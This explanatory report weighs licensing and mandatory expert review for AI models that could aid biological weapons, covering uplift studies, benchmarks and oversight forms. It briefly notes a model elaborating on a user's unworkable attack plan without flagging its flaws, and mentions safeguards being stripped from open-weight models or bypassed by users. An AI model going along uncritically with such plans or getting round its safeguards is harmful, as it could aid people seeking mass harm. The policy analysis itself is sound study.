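# Licensing and Mandatory Expert Review of AI Work That Could Aid Biological Weapons

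## Background: dual-use biology, AI models and the kinds of oversight

A biological weapon is a germ or toxin used deliberately to cause disease or death. The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, bans such weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that the treaty has no procedure for verifying that countries comply. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is also used in medicine, and AI models can now handle a good deal of it. They match or beat specialists on many written tests of weapons-relevant biology, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert group's review of the research.

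Governments therefore have to decide how to treat the companies and laboratories that build these models. They can rely on self-regulation, in which an industry or profession writes and enforces its own rules. Or they can require an outside expert review or a licence for some of the work. A licence is official permission without which an activity is illegal, and the authority can refuse or withdraw it.

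### Dual-use research

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. In 2005, for example, scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which by most estimates killed more people than the First World War. According to the University of Bradford's *Background Brief 3*, they wanted to learn how dangerous future strains might be and how those strains might spread, and to test existing countermeasures against the 1918 virus. The work caused considerable alarm because other people could apply it to weapons.

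Almost any advance in biology could help a wrongdoer, so officials define a narrower category, called dual-use research of concern. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, reproduces the US government's 2012 definition. It covers life-sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The words "reasonably" and "directly" narrow the category most, and applying them requires judgement from someone who knows the science. That is one reason why oversight of biology relies so heavily on expert panels.

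AI models raise the same problem. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information an AI model uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". This is a concern of biosecurity, which means protection against theft and deliberate misuse, as distinct from biosafety, which means protection against accidents.

### General-purpose models and biological AI tools

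General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, handle many subjects, including biology. A user can ask in ordinary language for help with understanding a paper, planning an experiment or working out why one failed. Biological AI tools are specialised models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or other biological features. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, can generate new DNA sequences.

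A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use of a model, such as trained refusal, an automatic filter or a check on users. The most common is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This can work for general-purpose models because a request in words usually reveals something of what the user wants, but it doesn't suit biological tools, because a string of DNA letters reveals very little. Chan and colleagues argue that control of biological tools therefore has to sit outside the model, in the choice of training data, the screening of outputs and the decision about who gets access.

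One survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools. Another study there assessed 57 leading tools in detail and rated 23% of them, about 13 tools, as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5%, or eight tools, were fully open source. A regulator could maintain a list that short, though it would need constant revision.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two ways AI can add to the danger. AI can lower barriers to entry, so that more people can use existing capabilities, or it can raise the ceiling of harm, so that skilled people can do what was previously impractical. Agents make it hard to attribute the first risk only to chatbots and the second only to biological tools. An agent is a general-purpose model that can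 operate other software through many steps without a person directing each one. Agents can already select a biological tool and carry out initial tasks with it. As they improve, someone who could not have run the tool alone may be able to run it through a conversation. A rule written for only one kind of model would not cover this combination of general-purpose model and biological tool.

Researchers measure an AI model's effect on users as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Good answers from a model may not lead to results in the lab, mainly because lab work also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. The evidence on uplift so far is mixed.

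### Hosted and open-weight models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can check who the users are, watch for abuse, close an account, or change the model quickly.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so its developer can no longer control its use. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the developer cannot see who is using the model or for what, and cannot trace misuse back to a source. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can remove the safeguards by further training and share the altered copy. Release is also irreversible,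 whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote that framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. Tse and colleagues are as definite about the benefits of openness as about the losses. Outside researchers can inspect an open model and check its developer's claims. Institutions with sensitive data can run it on their own premises, and poorer countries can adapt it without paying to train one. They also note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

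Open models lag closed ones by only a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). A regulator can order changes to a hosted model at any time, but an order about an open-weight model has to come before release to have much effect.

### Forms of oversight, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks five forms of oversight by legal force. The company itself can decline to do something, or an outsider can object to the work.

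| Form | Who decides whether the work goes ahead | What happens on a refusal | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company | A company that declines breaks no law and risks only its reputation | Whatever the company publishes |
| Duty to disclose | The company | Withholding the report breaks the law; an alarming report stops nothing by itself | The report, unless the law sends it only to a regulator |
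| Outside audit | The company, after an auditor's finding | An auditor can withhold approval; the company can usually proceed unless a law or contract makes approval a condition | A summary or redacted report |
| Mandatory expert review | A public body, on experts' advice | The work stops, or loses its public funding | Periodic reports without the sensitive parts |
| Licence | A public authority | Going ahead is illegal | Depends on the law; often a list of licence holders |

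AI companies make most of their voluntary commitments through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The developers did this by choice, under thresholds they had written themselves. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls such frameworks useful but finds them unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure.

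The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate biological risks and to report on them to the EU's AI Office. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, criticises the considerable discretion developers keep over how they test and what they write down. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, so officials have trouble comparing one company's assessment with another's.

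Audits address another weakness of disclosure, which is that the company is describing itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Another problem is that the company often pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs.

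Governments can do some of this checking themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models. Together with its British counterpart, it has found problems that developers then fixed before release. Governments can also approve private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check AI developers' safety claims. The Belfer Center recommends that such auditors enforce safety outcomes defined by the government, which would make their audits similar to licensing.

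Mandatory expert review is a legal duty to have qualified outsiders assess work before it proceeds or is released. One example from biology is the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July 2026, which covers experiments that could make a germ more dangerous. A scientist who wants federal money must first state in writing whether the project might do so. If it might, the scientist and a panel at the institution, with at least five expert members, weigh the risks against the benefits and, if an agency is considering the project for funding, draw up a plan to contain the risks. A single national review body of officials and specialists then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.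 The review body publishes a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details.

This policy has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it works through federal funding, so it only encourages institutions without that funding to follow it. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take legislation. Second, the policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern is involved. The review applies if someone plans to make the designed agent in a federally funded laboratory, but it does not cover the model that produced the design. A White House group will monitor developments.

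A licence closes the funding gap because it applies no matter who pays for the work, and it can remain in force after the first approval. The Belfer Center proposes a federal scheme for sensitive laboratory equipment in which the authority would verify the buyer, approve the purchase beforehand, register the owner and track any later transfer. A single law can combine the two strongest forms of oversight by making a licence conditional on an expert review.

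However, oversight with legal force does not always protect the public better than oversight without it. An authority that grants every application protects the public less than an unofficial auditor who knows what to look for.

### What a rule could cover

"Licensing AI" can mean at least five things, depending on which activity needs the permission.

A rule that applies to training a model acts earliest and could stop a dangerous model from being built. Brundage and colleagues note that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to outsiders, and a rule that begins at release comes too late to prevent that. But before a model is trained, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, so officials would have to judge by rough signs such as its size, intended use or data.

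At the release stage, the developer has a finished model to test, and officials can treat a hosted service differently from a download of the weights.

**Giving a user access.** Managed access means checking users' identity and purpose before giving them sensitive capabilities or data. Google DeepMind, for example, restricts its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers. A rule could set the standard for such checks. Managed access programmes also need scrutiny, because approved users may get a model with fewer restrictions, and GovAI finds that developers' risk evaluations cover these programmes less consistently than ordinary use.

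**Publishing research.** A scientific paper can spread a method as widely as a model can. No international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, according to *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) from the World Health Organization (WHO). Many journals check manuscripts voluntarily, but the practice is uneven. The September 2025 meeting behind WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* included established journals and a publisher of preprints, which are papers released before peer review. A duty imposed only on journals would not cover preprints.

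**Handling data.** Because the abilities of biological AI tools depend on their training data, some developers leave out the most dangerous data. The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability, and Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is insufficient. They also describe a proposal to grade biological datasets by their potential for misuse through AI and apply stricter controls to the riskier grades.

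Different groups hold these points of control. Developers decide on training and release, cloud companies can police access to the models they host, and editors decide what to print. Firms that make DNA and RNA to order can carry out synthesis screening, which means checking both the order and the customer. A licence for AI developers would apply to only some of these groups.

### Three questions for the decision

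Anyone choosing between self-regulation and mandatory oversight first needs to know how much risk AI models add beyond that from textbooks, published gene sequences and search engines. Chan and colleagues treat it as an open question whether an openly released model gives an attacker more than these sources do.

Voluntary measures can contain that risk only if companies keep their commitments and the safeguards work.

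The remaining question is whether mandatory oversight would work better than voluntary measures without doing too much harm. The Belfer Center sees a danger to national security in both heavy regulation, which could slow medical research and American AI development, and weak regulation, which could permit a catastrophe. Even if companies are failing to contain a large risk, a licence would not be justified if the people most likely to cause harm could get the same capability from a model outside its reach.

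## The argument that AI gives small groups access to weapons knowledge

The case for controlling AI models on biological grounds mostly concerns terrorists, cults and lone individuals. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from a Washington think tank, holds that the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century, and that language models could soon lower the informational barriers drastically. Written out, the argument runs:

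1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of expertise has stopped most of them.
3. AI models supply part of that expertise.
4. A single success could be catastrophic.
5. So wider access to capable models raises the expected harm.

Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so it can be large even when an attack is very unlikely. The argument implies that AI raises expected harm, but not by how much. A sceptic can accept the whole argument and still think the increase is too small to justify a licensing system.

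### Who would try

Some people want to cause mass harm, but there are few known cases. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, pursued biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Al-Qaeda's leaders were interested in weapons of mass destruction, and the Islamic State made mustard gas. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, challenges people who warn of AI-assisted bioterrorism to name an existing group with such ambitions, and asks why a disturbed loner would not just buy a rifle. Figures from the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), support Mauroni's point about the rifle. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, while the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five.

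Terrorists may prefer guns partly because biology is so hard, in which case the preference would weaken as biology got easier. The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes this view, arguing that bioterrorism has been rare mainly for technical reasons and that many people would be motivated to attempt it if the means were widely available. Nobody has good data on this. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that officials planning checks on DNA orders did much less work on customers' intent than on what the customers were ordering.

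Extremists are better educated than many people assume. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university. Of those, more than half had scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering. An engineer can probably follow technical advice but would not have learned laboratory biology as part of the degree.

### Why past attempts failed

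According to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, the cult Aum Shinrikyo had about $1 billion, and its specialists included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop but harmed no one. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used the nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, traced failures of this kind to organisation and management as much as to science. She compared Aum with the American, Soviet and South African state programmes and found the same constraints in all of them. Secrecy made these constraints worse because people learn laboratory skills by working together, while a covert programme keeps its members apart to avoid detection.

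The state programmes also show how long it can take to put written knowledge to use. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet anthrax weapon whose designers sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to make the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that American weapons scientists, who had started from scratch, told her they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

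These were military programmes, though, and a terrorist might settle for far less than an arsenal. The barriers also slowed the Soviet Union but did not stop it. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of scholarly reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, cite a report that the Soviet Union eventually produced "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria.

The 2001 anthrax letters are the main exception to non-state actors' record of failure. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government researcher with access to high-security laboratories, was solely responsible, but he died before any trial. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that participants in a Swiss project on research misuse called the letters the only large-scale misuse of research so far. If the FBI was right, the attacker who got furthest already had the expertise,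 which fits the second premise. But the case also shows a limit of managed access, because an insider like Ivins would pass a check on identity and professional purpose.

One reader of Olvera's essay objects that Aum was exceptionally incompetent and that another group might do better. The reader cites the followers of the guru Rajneesh, who contaminated restaurant food in Oregon in 1984, making hundreds of people ill but killing nobody. There are too few cases to tell whether skilled people haven't tried or whether those who tried weren't skilled enough.

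Past warnings have a poor record too. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that a US commission predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely biological, would come by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack came. Other writers expected home laboratories to put new organisms within reach of amateurs, but *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* was already treating this claim as a myth in 2014. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees the alarm over AI as the latest in this series. However, cheaper DNA synthesis made a step easier but left amateurs with nobody to ask when an experiment failed, whereas they can now ask a model.

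### Whether a model can stand in for tacit knowledge

Junaid Nabi, in War on the Rocks (2026), goes furthest, arguing that technical difficulty no longer holds back non-state actors because AI tools contain decades of elite virological expertise. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, is more careful in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. It argues that AI makes components of expert judgement cheap and available on demand, but acknowledges that real harm still requires someone to acquire materials and do physical work.

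Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a model's answer is one more set of written instructions. A beginner cannot tell when it is wrong, and even a correct answer needs adapting to local equipment and conditions. She also argues that tacit knowledge is more than a list of unrecorded tips. Some of it is personal and even unconscious, and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up.

Kathleen Vogel studied the scientists behind a landmark virus-synthesis experiment in the early 2000s. A visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year in their New York laboratory learning one delicate step. He mastered it there but could not repeat it after returning home. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel considers AI-aided biological weapons possible but still distant.

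Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They list what makes a technical project succeed, based on published virology and the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They argue that a language model can describe these elements in words. Their dialogues with three models from 2024 produced accurate guidance on a demanding virology task.

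That evidence has two weaknesses. The bomb-maker worked with chemicals, and living organisms vary in ways that chemicals do not. The dialogue also shows only that the guidance was accurate, and testing whether novices could carry it out would require laboratory trials with them.

The two sides are also partly describing different projects. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts every stage from choosing an agent to producing, stabilising and spreading it, and criticises other analysts for considering only the first. The analysts who worry most about AI are thinking of contagious viruses, which can cause an epidemic without industrial production. Ouagrham-Gormley's history is therefore stronger evidence about anthrax than about a pandemic, although she reports that Soviet production staff needed the same hands-on help with smallpox.

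Even people who stress tacit knowledge don't treat it as a permanent barrier. Olvera reports that the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise transferable in ways it isn't today. Tacit knowledge is a reason to think the danger is smaller now than AI models' written-test scores suggest, but it is a poor basis for a rule meant to last ten years.

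### What one success could do

Most successful attacks would not be catastrophes. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so an attack with it would mainly harm the people exposed. The fourth premise holds mainly for contagious diseases. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that a released virus would have about a one-in-five chance of causing an epidemic. The central estimate for deaths in such an epidemic is 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

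If those figures are right, nearly all the expected harm comes from a kind of event that has never happened, so a long record of feeble attacks offers limited reassurance. But concentrating on that kind of event risks overlooking other weapons. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) points out that chemical weapons and non-contagious agents could still kill many people, and that testing whether a model helps with a pandemic virus is a poor way to tell whether it helps with those.

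### A hypothetical calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people would attempt a mass-casualty biological attack in a given year if they could, that one in 1,000 of them has enough skill, and that one in 50 skilled attempts succeeds. That gives 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average. If AI models raised the share with enough skill fivefold and nothing else changed, the rate would rise to 0.1 a year, or one every 10 years.

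| Hypothetical case | People with intent | Share with enough skill | Chance a skilled attempt succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | One in 50 years |
| With AI | 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | One in 10 years |
| With AI, far fewer people with intent | 50 | 5 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | One in 200 years |
| With AI, but newcomers are less able | 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 for the original one, 1 in 500 for the four newcomers | One in about 36 years |

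AI directly changes the share of people with enough skill. If that share rises fivefold and nothing else changes, the risk also rises fivefold, whatever the other numbers are. But a government has to weigh the absolute increase in risk against the burden of a rule, and that increase depends on how many people have the intent, which nobody knows. People who become capable only with a model's help are probably worse at the work than people who were capable without it, so a fivefold rise in capable people might raise the risk by only 40%, as in the last row. AI could also raise the risk further by helping with planning or by tempting people who would never have tried.

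Righetti did this exercise with real estimates for "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five. The AI scenario is demanding, because models would have to enable an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help produce workable attack plans. With no further safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths per year rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were that the yearly probability would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

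The estimates agree more closely than the evidence warrants. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. A licence could look clearly worthwhile if the true figure is near 13% but hard to justify if it is near 0.15%.

### Whom AI helps most

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would within two to three years. They saw less-skilled actors and states as the chief threat. The argument for worrying about novices is that they vastly outnumber virologists.

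Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model this argument mathematically in *Who Should We Fear More*. An attacker must complete a chain of steps, and the chance of completing each one rises with the attacker's power, meaning skill and resources. In the model, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though such actors are rare and weak ones are common. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

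If AI takes over some of the steps in making a biological weapon, the danger shifts towards amateurs. Suppose a weak actor has a 50% chance of success at each step, a strong actor has a 90% chance, and there are 100 weak actors for every strong one. Over ten steps, a weak actor succeeds about one time in 1,000 and a strong one about one time in three, so the strong actor is a bigger danger than all 100 weak ones together. If AI leaves only three steps, the 100 weak actors together are about 17 times as dangerous as the strong one.

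Montague (2023) highlights Sandberg and Nelson's own caveat that their conclusion about which actors matter most might not hold if one step were much harder than the rest. An AI model that made nine steps easy would change little if the tenth still took years of lab work. The dispute over tacit knowledge is largely about whether such a step exists.

Experts can judge whether a model's answer is right, so an imperfect model can be useful to them before it is useful to novices. A government that waited for novices to succeed in trials would therefore learn of the danger late. But some experts already know enough to do harm, and a model adds little to what they can do.

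Righetti estimates the expected number of attempts by capable people by multiplying each group's headcount, skill and willingness to try. In the central estimates, biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience account for about half of these attempts without AI. In the AI scenario, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering account for roughly 70%. This result follows from the assumption that AI helps this group a great deal, so it shows where the danger would lie if the assumption holds but isn't evidence for the assumption.

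If novices are the main worry, a rule should focus on public chatbots, but if experts are, a regulator should look harder at biological AI tools and managed access programmes. Hersman and Nelson think the whole debate focuses too much on the lone virus terrorist and too little on states and organised groups. Anthropic's report on suspicious biological uses of its models in 2026 also stressed state actors.

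### Accidents by well-meaning people

A model that makes biology easier also lets more people who mean no harm attempt it. CNAS, a Washington security think tank, argued in 2024 that policymakers have historically underrated the risks from well-intentioned scientists' routine work. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* applies this point to AI and expects AI to increase both the volume of advanced biological work and the number of people attempting it. The paper raises concerns about a "gray zone" of hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and new entrants who handle dangerous materials without proper safety systems.

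Anyone who does the work can cause an accident, including the great majority who would never attack anyone, so accidents remain a reason for oversight even if Mauroni is right that hardly anyone wants a biological weapon. However, an accident usually does much less harm than an attack. GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent but mostly of limited consequence, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. It wants work on accidents to support measures against deliberate attack, not replace them.

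Checking customers' motives would not screen out a careless hobbyist. GovAI therefore proposes that users show evidence of biosafety certification, or a similar assurance, before they get managed access to models with high-risk biological capabilities.

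## Measuring how much AI helps: benchmarks, planning studies and laboratory trials

The danger from AI-assisted novices depends largely on how much the models help them, which researchers have measured in three ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model works through alone. In a planning study, researchers compare written or computer-based work done by people with and without an AI model. In a laboratory trial, they compare how the two groups do the physical work.

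Benchmarks cost little enough to run on every new model. A low score is good evidence that a model can't replace a specialist, but a high score shows only that the model can give good advice. Planning studies test whether people can get that advice from a model and understand it, though a plan that seems sound may still fail in practice. Laboratory trials test whether people can carry out the work, but they take so long that the models used are out of date by the time the results appear.

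So far, models have beaten experts on benchmarks, and AI has helped novices a great deal with written biology problems. But in the largest laboratory trial, AI made no significant difference to how many novices finished the work.

### Benchmarks

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, in 2025. Its questions are about laboratory work that has gone wrong, and many include a photograph. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style tests miss troubleshooting, which draws on what scientists pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations. The test is meant to measure this tacit knowledge in writing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three public benchmarks that AI companies use most, and says its designers intended the answers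 to be impossible to find online.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

The test no longer distinguishes between the newest models. Anthropic's three most recent scores ranged from 55% to 59%, and one model's score changed by four points just because the company updated how it ran the test. The test also can no longer indicate that a model is safe. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti points out that companies could once cite scores below the experts' level to help rule out danger, but that they no longer can on most biology benchmarks.

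SecureBio now publishes a dashboard that covers nine AI companies, more than three years and over a dozen measures, and combines the results into one number, the Bio Capabilities Index. The dashboard shows that leading models have passed the experts' scores and are still improving. The index is useful for following the trend, but a single number does not show whether a model has improved at something an attacker would need.

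Refusals make scores harder to interpret. In one outside test, SecureBio compared an unreleased model with Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, which refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two benchmarks. Both outscored the new model on the questions they did answer. If a tester counts each refusal as a wrong answer, a capable model with strict safeguards gets a low score. That score may be the right measure of what an ordinary user gets, but it understates what someone could get by defeating the safeguards.

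Newer benchmarks test what models can do as well as what they know. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that AI agents consistently matched or beat biologists with doctorates on a set of computer tasks that followed well-documented procedures. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could operate biological AI tools. Seven of the 15 models refused every task. The best three of the rest scored between 0.88 and 0.92 out of 1 for planning the work, compared with 0.55 for 11 human experts. The experts did at least as well as any model at running the main design tool.

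Only one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got each of the eight steps completely right at least once in ten tries. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates for the individual steps to estimate the chance of completing the whole job. This gives Gemini 3 Pro about a 3% chance, even though the testers supplied correct results from earlier steps wherever a later one needed them. All 15 models tested date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

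In November 2026 OpenAI added a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that tests built on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary work. Using raw data should make the scores more informative about laboratory work, but even a benchmark with realistic tasks tests the AI without a human user.

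### Novices at a computer

The first sizeable planning studies date from early 2024. RAND, a US research institute, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with language models and those made with the internet alone. (A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large.) OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

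These two results differ more than they appear to, because RAND's participants used public versions of the models and ran into refusals, while OpenAI supplied research versions with weaker safeguards. Both studies are also out of date, since they tested models far weaker than those that followed. By 2025, Anthropic was finding notable uplift in its own trials with novices.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. (An LLM is a large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and worked through written questions for two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 knew some science and programming, and most did a single longer task, either with AI or without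 it. Participants with AI could consult several leading models from 2025 and compare their answers. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Participants with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. The whole interval is well above 1, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The percentages are low partly because marking was strict, and on several tests participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list.

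On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. The novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other benchmarks that had expert scores.

However, the models often did better alone than when novices were using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is reassuring for an estimate of risk because novices got less help from the models than they could have, but it is also worrying because they could get more just by learning to use them, without any advance in AI.

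Participants with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can waste weeks of work.

On one long virology task, participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that mattered most for the task, and they suspect that this removed AI's benefit. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding the right source, and it would help less if they already knew where to look. The evidence for this is weak, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

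In the study's most alarming result, 89.6% of the participants with AI did not complain in their written comments of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence of how the safeguards would work against someone openly planning an attack. The results on written questions come from only ten people, a few of whom found some of the questions online.

### Biologists outside their specialty

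AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the tests they ran on it. These cards are the main public source of information on how much current models help trained scientists.

In April 2026, Anthropic tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview without its usual refusals. The company asked biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure within 16 hours. Graders looked for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

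The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these fatal mistakes on average, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Ten biologists with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a protocol that would have worked, and the best one had two fatal mistakes. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

With groups this small, differences between models mean little. In an earlier trial, ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal mistakes, fewer than the group with its successor. That may be because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, or it may be chance. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes in five further runs as an agent without a biologist. As in the study of novices, the human users seem to have added little to what the model could do alone.

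Anthropic also gave ten biologists access to Mythos Preview and asked each for a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. Graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases the model elaborated on a user's idea without pointing out that it was unworkable. Someone who already knew the field would have been more likely to notice the flaw.

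More than a dozen specialists rated the model's usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which indicates that the model saves an expert meaningful time. No one gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights that only a few world-leading experts could provide. In September 2026, biology experts gave Claude Mythos 5.1 the same median. These ratings are expert opinions about usefulness, and Anthropic did not compare them with how the same experts performed without the model.

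Anthropic tried another approach with Mythos 5.1, giving five teams 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. The biologists were plant-disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

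Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without one, so the exercise cannot show how much the model contributed, and five teams is a very small sample. Still, the result suggests that biologists from neighbouring fields deserve more attention in a debate that focuses on novices and virologists. These biologists already have laboratory skills, and they greatly outnumber the specialists in any one disease.

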